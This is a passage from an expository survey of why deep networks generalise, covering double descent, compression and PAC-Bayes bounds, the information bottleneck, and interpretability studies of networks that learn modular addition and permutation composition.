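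Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose inputs each have a short informative part and a long part that is noise. The classifier mostly learns the informative part, but it also keeps a faint trace of the noise in each training example. On new inputs, whose noise is unrelated, these traces almost cancel out and the classifier is nearly always right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes all the traces count against the correct answer, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the altered set is as likely to be drawn as the original. So for almost any sample, the classifier trained on its noise-reversed copy gets the whole sample wrong, even though it is nearly always right on new inputs. A bound that covers all these classifiers at once has to allow for a gap of nearly 100 per cent between training and test error.

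The proof covers a few constructed settings, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes weight decay. Still, the natural repair after the random-label experiment was to restrict the class to functions that training finds, and in these settings even the most extreme version of that repair fails. Generalisation concerns how one particular function performs on typical data, and a guarantee that covers a whole set of functions can greatly overestimate the error of each one.

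### Double descent in linear regression

Statistics textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U-shape as a model gains parameters, falling while the model is too simple to capture the pattern and rising once it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent, in which test error often peaks when a model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as more are added. Deep networks made double descent famous, but it also appears in models simple enough to solve by hand, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces reports of it back to at least 1989.

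Linear regression with n training examples and d features means finding weights w such that Xw = y, where each row of X holds the features of one example and y holds the noisy values to predict. If d is larger than n, infinitely many choices of w fit perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent starting from zero ends at one particular choice. Every step adds multiples of the training examples to w, so w is always a weighted sum of them. Only one such sum fits all the data, and it is the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning that its squared weights have the smallest total.

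Now let the features be independent random numbers from the same bell curve. Part of the expected test error comes from noise in the training data, and statisticians call it the variance. In units of the noise itself, it is

d/(n − d − 1) when d is below n − 1
n/(d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1

With 100 examples, this gives the values below. The last column shows how much of the true relation the fit misses on average.

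| Features (d) | Variance | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 95 | 24 | 0% |
| 105 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

The peak comes from how fitting turns noise in y into errors in w. The matrix X stretches a weight vector by different factors in different directions. To reproduce noise in a direction that X stretches by a factor s, the weights must include that noise divided by s, so the variance is the expected sum of 1/s² over these directions. When d is close to n, at least one s tends to be near zero, so a little noise produces very large weights. When d is far above n, the training examples are almost perpendicular and each has a squared length of about d. Every s² is then about d, and the sum is about n/d, or 0.1 for 1,000 features.

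Surprisingly, the formula also implies that adding data can make the fit far worse. With 105 features, doubling the number of examples from 50 to 100 raises the variance from 0.93 to 25, because it moves the peak close to 105 features.

The variance leaves out bias, the error that would remain even without noise. If the true relation uses all d features, the smallest-norm fit recovers a share n/d of it on average and misses the rest. At 1,000 features the variance is low mainly because the fit hardly responds to anything. If the signal is five times as strong as the noise, bias and variance add up to about 25 at 105 features, 3.5 at 200 and 4.6 at 1,000. There is a second descent, but it doesn't lead to a good model, since always predicting zero would give an error of 5.

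For extra features to improve predictions, they have to carry overlapping information. In Wilson's linear example, every feature is the right answer plus its own random error. The smallest-norm solution spreads its weight over many features, because a thousand small weights have a much smaller sum of squares than a single weight equal to their sum. Spreading the weight averages out the errors, so more features mean better predictions. The same preference for a small norm is nearly useless when the features are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller norm does not always mean a better solution. When they preprocessed images of digits before fitting a linear model, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved.

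### Whether the algebra carries over to networks

The algebra is hard to improve on as an explanation of the peak. It gives the peak's location and height, and anyone can change n or d and watch the peak move as predicted. It describes average behaviour on typical data, whereas the classical bounds describe the worst case. Simon and colleagues name accurate average-case predictions as one mark of the theory they see emerging. But the algebra assumes that gradient descent chooses weights for features fixed in advance, and most networks learn their features.

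In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) calls similar results about training in shallow linear networks "how-possibly" explanations, because deep networks may behave the same way for other reasons. The link to real networks is strongest under lazy training, where a network's internal features stay almost fixed and it behaves much like a linear model. Under rich training, where the features change substantially, the link is an analogy that needs evidence.

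Wilson widened the layers of ResNet-18, a common image network, and found double descent in its test loss on CIFAR-100. Wilson also measured the network's effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space in which a small change would noticeably raise the loss. In both the network and the linear example, this number rose until the model could fit the training data, then fell along with the test loss. This suggests that the data determine fewer parameters in a wide network, even though it has more of them. But this is a correlation across widths, and nobody has derived the relationship for ResNet-18 as one can for the linear case.

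Other work also gives reasons not to treat the double descent curve as a law of learning. *A U-turn on double descent*, a 2023 paper by Curth and colleagues that Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, argues that in several simpler methods the second descent disappears when one counts effective parameters, leaving the old U-shape. It doesn't address deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) refers to later work by Belkin and colleagues in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on how the data interact with the method's inductive bias, so the number of parameters is only a proxy for whatever determines the error.

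### Fewer bits, smaller gap

In Wilson's view, theorists had a suitable measure of complexity all along and were mostly using the wrong one. Instead of measuring the class, one can measure the trained model by the number of bits needed to describe it. Suppose a model takes K bits in some code fixed before anyone saw the data, and n is the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

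test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. The chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all the candidate models at once. One can divide the permitted failure probability, δ, unequally among them, giving a model described in K bits the share δ/2^K. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the formula.

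With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model described in 10,000 bits has a gap of at most about 0.26, or 26 percentage points. For a million bits the formula gives 2.6, which is meaningless for an error rate. The bound falls below 1 only if the description fits into about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, that is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, so the bound is informative only if the trained network can be compressed that far.

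The same arithmetic shows why the random-label experiment doesn't contradict this kind of bound. Specifying a typical random labelling of 50,000 images, with ten possible labels each, takes about 166,000 bits, and no model that reproduces it can have a much shorter description. The formula then gives a bound of at least 1.07 on the gap between training and test error, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. This is the correct result, since such a network doesn't generalise. Zhang and colleagues later asked that any proposed measure of generalisation differ between true and random labels. Wilson observes that compressed size meets this requirement, unlike the classical measures of capacity.

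PAC-Bayes bounds refine the idea by covering a distribution of models instead of a single one. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the weights can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. The bound then replaces K ln 2 with a measure of how far the distribution of acceptable models differs from one fixed in advance. Using such bounds, Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

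Extending these bounds to language models took further work, because their loss has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent of one another. The loss is unlimited because a model can assign an arbitrarily small probability to the word that comes next. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues overcame both problems and by 2024 had non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. Some of these bounds become tighter as the models grow. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues derived bounds for models trained under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In their analysis, larger models have smaller generalisation gaps, partly because their loss varies less from word to word and partly because their weights tolerate coarser rounding.

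All these results bound only the average loss on new text of the kind the model was trained on, and a model with a low average loss on the next word can still give wrong answers.

Wilson concludes from them that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, generalisation depends on a soft inductive bias, meaning a very flexible class of functions combined with a preference for the simpler ones that fit the data. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. It can fit pure noise exactly, but if the points lie on a line, the fitted curve is that line. Wilson also reproduced the experiments with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a classical statistical method with no learned features. It fitted every label and still generalised reasonably well.

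Geiping and colleagues trained large networks with the full data at each step and found that they generalised nearly as well as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random part of the data. This is evidence against the popular explanation that this randomness is why training produces compressible models. Chiang and colleagues guessed weights at random until the training loss was low, and even these networks were competitive. Wilson suggests that flat solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect, fill far more of parameter space than other solutions, so almost any search will find one. Flat solutions are also more compressible, because their weights can be less precise and so need fewer bits. But Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, which is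 close to the original question of why large networks generalise.

### Does a bound explain or only certify?

If all we wanted was a certificate, compression bounds would be a poor way to get one. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images that play no part in training. Measuring a finished network's accuracy on them gives its true error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, by the same formula with K set to zero and n to 10,000. Where held-out data are plentiful, the reason to prefer a bound that is looser and much harder to compute must be that it helps us understand something. (Another route, which starts from a known circuit, aims to prove a model's accuracy from what its parts do.)

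Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that it does. The classical theory had a theorem linking the simplicity of a class of functions to generalisation, and the theorem made no assumptions about which functions were likely to be true. Newer accounts, including Wilson's, appeal instead to the simplicity of individual models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for these accounts and argue that they rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on a theorem. They argue this partly because the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. Someone could give a wildly irregular function a one-bit name in advance, and the compression bound would then treat it as extremely simple. The bound would still be valid, because its tightness comes from having a short list of candidates drawn up before seeing the data, whether or not the functions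 on the list are simple in any ordinary sense.

A defender of compression bounds can reply that they are theorems about individual models and assume only the usual independent draws. One stores the network in a file, counts the bits and calculates the guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only when models that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, and that this depends on the data. Lotfi and colleagues themselves appeal to the large amount of structure in real datasets.

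Both sides seem right, but about different questions. If a network fits 50,000 images and can be compressed into a small file, the theorem shows why its failure on new images would be a remarkable coincidence. It doesn't show why the network can be compressed. Like the strawberry argument, the theorem also works in reverse. If a network fits its training data perfectly and fails on new data, we can infer that it has no short description, but the reason it has none is that somebody shuffled the labels. The explanation therefore has to start from the data, because regular data allow a network to be both compressible and accurate. Without some account of those regularities, a small file is partly a sign that the network will generalise rather than an explanation of why it does.

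There are several ways to supply the missing fact. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the claim that the world as a whole is simple, and find that it requires strong metaphysical assumptions but explains little. They also consider whether people produce simple datasets by the way they collect and classify things, which is plausible for labelled photographs but less so for text taken from the internet. A third approach is to look for regularities in one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward do this for images, whose pixels are correlated in specific ways that are similar at different scales, and argue that deep networks are well suited to finding this structure. Explaining each domain separately also fits the evidence that a simplicity bias isn't always helpful. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks are close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tabular data.

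This approach gives up on a universal law, as Sterkenburg and colleagues say, but it makes the explanation more testable. Researchers can remove a regularity from the data, retrain the network and see whether it still generalises.

### The information bottleneck

One theory tried to bring the data, the network and the course of training into a single account. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that networks generalise because their layers learn to forget. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and T the signal in some layer. The mutual information I(T;Y) is the number of bits that T gives about Y. The ideal layer in this theory minimises

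I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets how much information about the answer is worth. Such a layer is a bottleneck that lets through what matters for the answer and little else. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases. A layer first gains information about the answer, and then, in a much longer compression phase, it loses information about the input. They attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and thought that it produced generalisation.

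In *Understanding deep learning with statistical relevance* (2022), Räz argues that this theory offers a recognised kind of explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that we explain an outcome by sorting cases into groups with different probabilities of that outcome, until no further relevant fact would split a group. Räz proves that this sorting is equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the answer and nothing more. The bottleneck formula generalises this idea. In the addition table, the minimal summary of a pair of numbers is their sum modulo 113. It sorts 12,769 pairs into 113 groups, putting 100 + 50 in the same group as 36 + 1. A layer that kept only the group would lack the information needed to memorise individual pairs. The explanation is structural because it doesn't depend on which units carry the summary or how they compute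 it.

Salmon later came to think that statistical relevance was not enough and that explanations must also trace causes. The information bottleneck shows why one might want this. As Räz describes it, the method uses the model and its optimisation to explain the function the network ends up computing, so it involves a claim about what training does. Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested that claim in 2018 and found that the compression phase depends on the activation function. It appeared in networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. As the weights grew, the units were pushed towards these extremes, and the measured information about the input fell. Networks with ReLU units, which have no upper limit, mostly showed no such phase and generalised anyway. Compression also appeared when the experimenters removed the randomness from gradient descent, and some networks compressed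 without generalising well. These results don't affect Räz's proof, which concerns what an ideal summary would be.

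## Modular addition: the circuit inside the network

Nanda and colleagues worked out from a network's weights nearly all of the computation it uses to add two numbers modulo 113. Generalisation bounds and the information bottleneck do not identify the computation a particular network carries out. The network is a single-layer transformer that receives the two numbers and an equals sign. It represents each symbol with a learned list of 128 values, called an embedding. Four attention heads, which move information between positions, bring information about both numbers to the equals sign. A layer of 512 units then processes this information, and a final matrix turns the units' outputs into 113 scores.

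### From two numbers to 113 scores

The circuit adds numbers by treating them as angles on a dial. At frequency k, adding 1 turns the dial by k/113 of a full circle, so the number n is at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. For each frequency the network uses, the computation has three steps.

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the inputs a and b.
2. The attention heads and the units combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
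   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The final matrix compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The last cosine is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The score for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the network's frequencies.

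Step 2 requires multiplication, whereas most parts of a network only add up weighted inputs. Attention heads can multiply, because they scale the information they move by a weight that depends on the inputs. Here the weight on the first number is roughly one half plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. Two of the four heads multiply this weight by another wave of the same frequency, which gives the kind of products the identities need. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings.

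The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. At frequency 1, each number takes up a seventh of a turn, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Step 2 gives

cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. Step 3 then gives the scores below, with the same calculation repeated at frequencies 2 and 3.

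| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone would be enough to pick the right answer, 2, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 would come close, scoring 0.62 each. More frequencies help because an answer that is near 2 on one dial is far from it on another. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5.

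The problem is worse modulo 113. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, so five frequencies are enough for a comfortable gap.

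### Checking the circuit

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network adds in this way by comparing the formulas with its internal signals and then overwriting parts of the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million scores, which cover every pair of inputs and every possible answer. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the outputs of those 433 units with the formula's values raised the test loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

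The ablations were more decisive. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also found that the final matrix reads almost entirely from ten directions in the units' outputs, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Replacing the network's computation with a description that left out something important would be unlikely to lower the loss.

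Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also added angles, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found variants of the algorithm in every network that generalised under weight decay, including two-layer networks and networks trained on other moduli.

### Following the circuit through training

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for the circuit in earlier snapshots of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the scores, and a low value means the circuit can do the task by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the five frequencies are removed and everything else is kept. It is high when the network depends on the circuit even for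 cells it could have memorised.

| Phase | Training steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; test loss stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, and so does the weight norm |

Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the circuit is already in place. Until then, the remains of the memorised solution interfere with the circuit's answers on hidden cells. Keeping only the five frequencies removes this interference, and accuracy then rises earlier than it does for the whole network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a model as reaching "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and discovers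 a compact circuit that connects them. The addition network did these two things separately, forming the circuit over thousands of steps before shedding what it had memorised.

An etiological explanation of grokking therefore doesn't have to account for a sudden discovery. Nanda and colleagues also give a plausible reason why training replaces memorisation with the circuit. Both solutions fit the training data, but the circuit does so with smaller weights, which weight decay favours. When they trained without weight decay or any other regularisation, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form.

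The timing of the transition remains unexplained. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights had all finished memorising by about step 1,400, but they formed the circuit and cleaned up at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots. This is less of a limitation for addition, because one can calculate the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest. This method gives broadly similar curves and doesn't require knowing in advance which frequencies the network will use, though one must still know that it will use waves.

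*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to such measures. They describe networks after weight decay has made the weights small, but nobody has proved that small weights require the properties described. The paper proposes that weight decay spaces the embeddings evenly, and that test accuracy then depends on whether each hidden cell has suitable training cells nearby. By choosing the training cells deliberately, Gu and colleagues could set an upper limit on test accuracy. Their own progress measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, follows the test loss closely and is simple to compute, but it is not obviously easier to interpret. At frequency 35, consecutive numbers are more than 110 degrees apart on the dial, so a falling distance may show little more than shrinking embeddings.

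### The clock and the pizza

Whether the circuit explains addition networks in general depends on how much it varies between them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that both inputs always had the same weight. Attention in these networks cannot multiply waves, but the networks still learned to add, using a different algorithm.

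Zhong and colleagues call the angle-adding algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers on a dial. The Pizza then takes the point midway between the two numbers, inside the dial. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The Pizza is named after the slices these lines make.

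In more detail, the midpoint lies on a line at half the summed angle, t = w(a+b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The network has to double t to recover the sum, and it can do so approximately without multiplying anything, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

ReLU units compute absolute values easily. The resulting score for an answer c is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

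|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor causes a distinctive weakness. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the right answer to both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 is 2, but it scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 3 + 6. The second score is low because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, they kept one dial at a time and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. With one dial, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and the errors occurred at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three dials, it got 91.4 per cent right, because pairs that are opposite on one dial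 are not opposite on the others.

They then varied how much attention could depend on the inputs. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks needed more flexibility to switch. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the algorithm depends on the relative strength of attention and the ordinary layers. Some networks may use the Clock on some dials and the Pizza on others.

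Many networks did not clearly fit either description. Among one-layer networks with perfect test accuracy, only 34 per cent had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' measure. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. An embedding whose main directions each mix two frequencies would fail this strict measure, so some of these networks may still use waves. Zhong and colleagues left the networks without circular embeddings for later work.

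### The dispute over permutations

For permutations, researchers disagreed even about networks with the same design and task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. These combinations form a table like the addition table, with 120 rows and columns, except that the order of the two rearrangements matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for combining two elements a and b of any finite group, such as numbers under modular addition or permutations. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c and adds up the diagonal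 entries. This total, the trace, is largest when c is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the circuit found by Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

The evidence was similar to that for addition. In a network trained on permutations of five objects, traces from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Removing the product for the larger representation from the units' outputs raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Networks with different random starts differed in which representations they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks learn circuits from the same family, but that which circuits each network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

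Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the one-dimensional case, where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. They argued that the units sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized sets whose members share a property. Suppose a unit has to detect whether a combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to one of five places, and the second must then move whatever is in that place to place 5. The unit gives each of the five places a different number, such as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. It adds the number for the place where the first permutation puts object 1, and subtracts the number for the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 5. If the two places match, the result is zero.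 With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, the network can identify the combined permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening on 128 networks:

- Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs reduced average accuracy from almost 100 per cent to 1 per cent, as expected if each input has its own way of sorting permutations.
- Reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it unchanged. The numbers still cancel if both signs change.
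- Replacing the ReLU units with units that compute absolute values lowered the loss. A ReLU unit misses a mismatch when the total is negative, while an absolute value registers it either way.

The last result is hard to explain if the units are multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues also showed why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. They proved that the trace correlates with the number of cosets that the right answer and c share, so a network that sorts permutations into cosets would produce similar scores. The ablations could not distinguish the two accounts either, because both imply that the same weights are important.

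Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In each circuit, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves. For five objects, for example, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The units' weights come from pairs of these vectors. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues found representations in the weights and why Stander and colleagues found units that take only a few distinct values. Wu and colleagues used their account to prove an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on this task, whereas the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. More than half of the networks still lack such a guarantee, so the new account may also be incomplete.

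Ablation can show that a component matters, but two different accounts of what the component computes may predict the same damage. In this dispute, researchers distinguished between the accounts using interventions for which the accounts predicted different results, such as replacing the ReLU units. Researchers reached conflicting explanations even for this small, well-understood task, so a single successful ablation should be treated as weaker evidence in a language model, where nobody knows the right algorithm beforehand.

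### One algorithm behind the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock, the Pizza and simpler networks without attention are all versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

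A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but waves provide an approximate substitute. A wave of frequency 11 modulo 66 repeats exactly every six numbers, so a unit that follows it responds equally to numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the wave almost repeats every six numbers, and the unit responds to a set of nearly equivalent numbers, called an approximate coset. One such set only narrows down the sum, but combining sets from several frequencies leaves one clear candidate.

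A theorem in the paper shows how many frequencies are enough. If n is the modulus and the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, seven random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead greater than a quarter of the maximum. Doubling the modulus raises the required number of frequencies by only about one. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of the modulus. This held for both kinds of transformer and for networks without attention, whether or not the modulus was prime. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings instead used all the available frequencies.

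This account applies to more networks because it leaves out how each network combines its waves, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Someone who knew only the abstract algorithm could not predict that a Pizza network reduced to one dial would fail on pairs of numbers opposite each other on the dial. But the account can explain why very different circuits all work, much as a minimal model explains why different fluids flow alike. The theorem assumes that the units follow waves, so it doesn't explain why Fourier features arise.

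### How many units the circuit uses

Two networks can run the same algorithm and still differ in how many units do the work. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 while varying the learning rule, meaning the method that calculates a learning signal for each weight together with the method that turns these signals into updates. They measured the size of the circuit by

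effective number of units = (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ²

where aⱼ is the overall size of unit j's outgoing weights. If all 256 units in a layer have equally large outgoing weights, the result is 256. If only one has any, it is 1.

With a standard learning rule, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective units, and about 84 of its 256 units were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues suspected that this was because some units receive much weaker gradients than others, too weak to counteract weight decay. They rescaled the gradients so that every unit's gradient had the same size but kept its direction. This raised the number of effective units to 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent, but the networks still used waves, and a trigonometric formula fitted to either network's scores classified every hidden pair correctly. In layers of 2,048 units, the standard rule produced 332 effective units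 and the modified rule produced 2,046.

Addition therefore does not require a small circuit. The small circuit develops during the delay before generalisation. Under the standard rule, nearly all the units took part when the networks first fitted their training data, but the effective share of units had fallen to between 59 and 67 per cent by the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent. Even after a network had generalised, switching to equalised gradients spread the circuit over more units again.

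When Sager and colleagues deleted random units, networks with spread-out circuits performed better than those with small circuits. The networks with small circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast after addition, largely by using units that had been almost inactive. Deleting a unit to judge its importance could therefore give different results in two networks that add in the same way.

The learning rules that led to grokking in these experiments, including one that replaces the usual gradient with a signal from a feedback controller, all produced the same wave-based algorithm. The choice among these rules can explain how many units take part, but not why the networks use waves.

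## Modular addition: deriving the features from symmetry and margin

One can derive the waves mathematically, without examining a trained network, from the addition table, the network's design and an assumption about which solutions training favours. Morwani and colleagues assume that training favours a large margin. Marchetti and colleagues assume only that the network respects a symmetry, though their conditions matter a great deal. More recent work tries to replace such assumptions with an account of training itself.

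### The largest margin for a given size

The margin on one cell of the table is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any cell. Making all the weights larger increases it, so margins can only be compared fairly between networks with the same weight norm. Margin matters because Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that if training includes a very small penalty on the weight norm, the network with the lowest possible loss has almost the largest possible margin for its norm.

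Morwani and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer. Each unit adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, squares the total and contributes to the score of each answer c:

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

They measure the size of a network by taking the length of each unit's list of weights, cubing it, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. For a prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) units, they prove that the largest possible margin at size 1 is

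√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

In every network that reaches this margin, each unit's u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Every available frequency appears in at least one unit of such a network, which means all 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113.

The proof rewrites each unit's weights as a sum of waves, which is possible for any list of numbers. Waves of different frequencies cancel out when averaged over the table, so a unit's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three strengths, one each for u, v and w. The squared strengths can add up to no more than a fixed total. Halving one frequency's share of that total multiplies each strength by 0.71, and therefore their product by 0.354. A unit that divides the total equally between two frequencies contributes 2 × 0.354, or about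 71 per cent of what it would contribute with one.

The network as a whole still needs many frequencies because its margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. The best arrangement gives all the wrong answers the same score, as the three frequencies together did in the worked example modulo 7.

Morwani and colleagues built a network that fills in every cell of the addition table without relying on a few waves. It is a lookup table, with a separate pair of units for each cell. Modulo 113, its margin is at best about 7.6 times smaller than the maximum at the same size, and this factor grows with the square root of the modulus. A preference for large margins therefore strongly favours waves.

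Trained networks came close to the prediction. In networks with 500 squaring units that learned addition modulo 71, almost all of each unit's power was in one frequency, and the margin approached the theoretical maximum. With ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, which the theorem does not cover, about 90 per cent of each unit's power was in one frequency. Across their units, both kinds of network used all the frequencies about equally.

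However, the theorem assumes that the training data include the whole table, so there are no hidden cells to generalise to. It explains why the best network has this form, but it does not show that training on part of the table favours the same form.

### Waves from symmetry

Marchetti and colleagues' proof does not use margins. Their simplest case is a unit whose input is a signal, a list of d numbers arranged in a circle. Its weights are complex numbers, which one can picture as arrows with a length and a direction. The unit multiplies each value in the signal by the corresponding weight and adds up the results, and its output depends on the length of the resulting arrow. The proof has four steps.

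1. Assume that moving the signal one place around the circle never changes the output. Moving the weights one place the other way has the same effect as moving the signal, so the moved weights compute the same function as the original ones.
2. The theorem covers only networks in which two sets of weights of equal size can compute the same function in just one way: each unit's weights in one set are those in the other, all turned by the same angle. Moving the weights one place must therefore turn them all by some fixed angle.
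3. After d moves the weights are back where they started, so d of these turns make a whole number of full circles.
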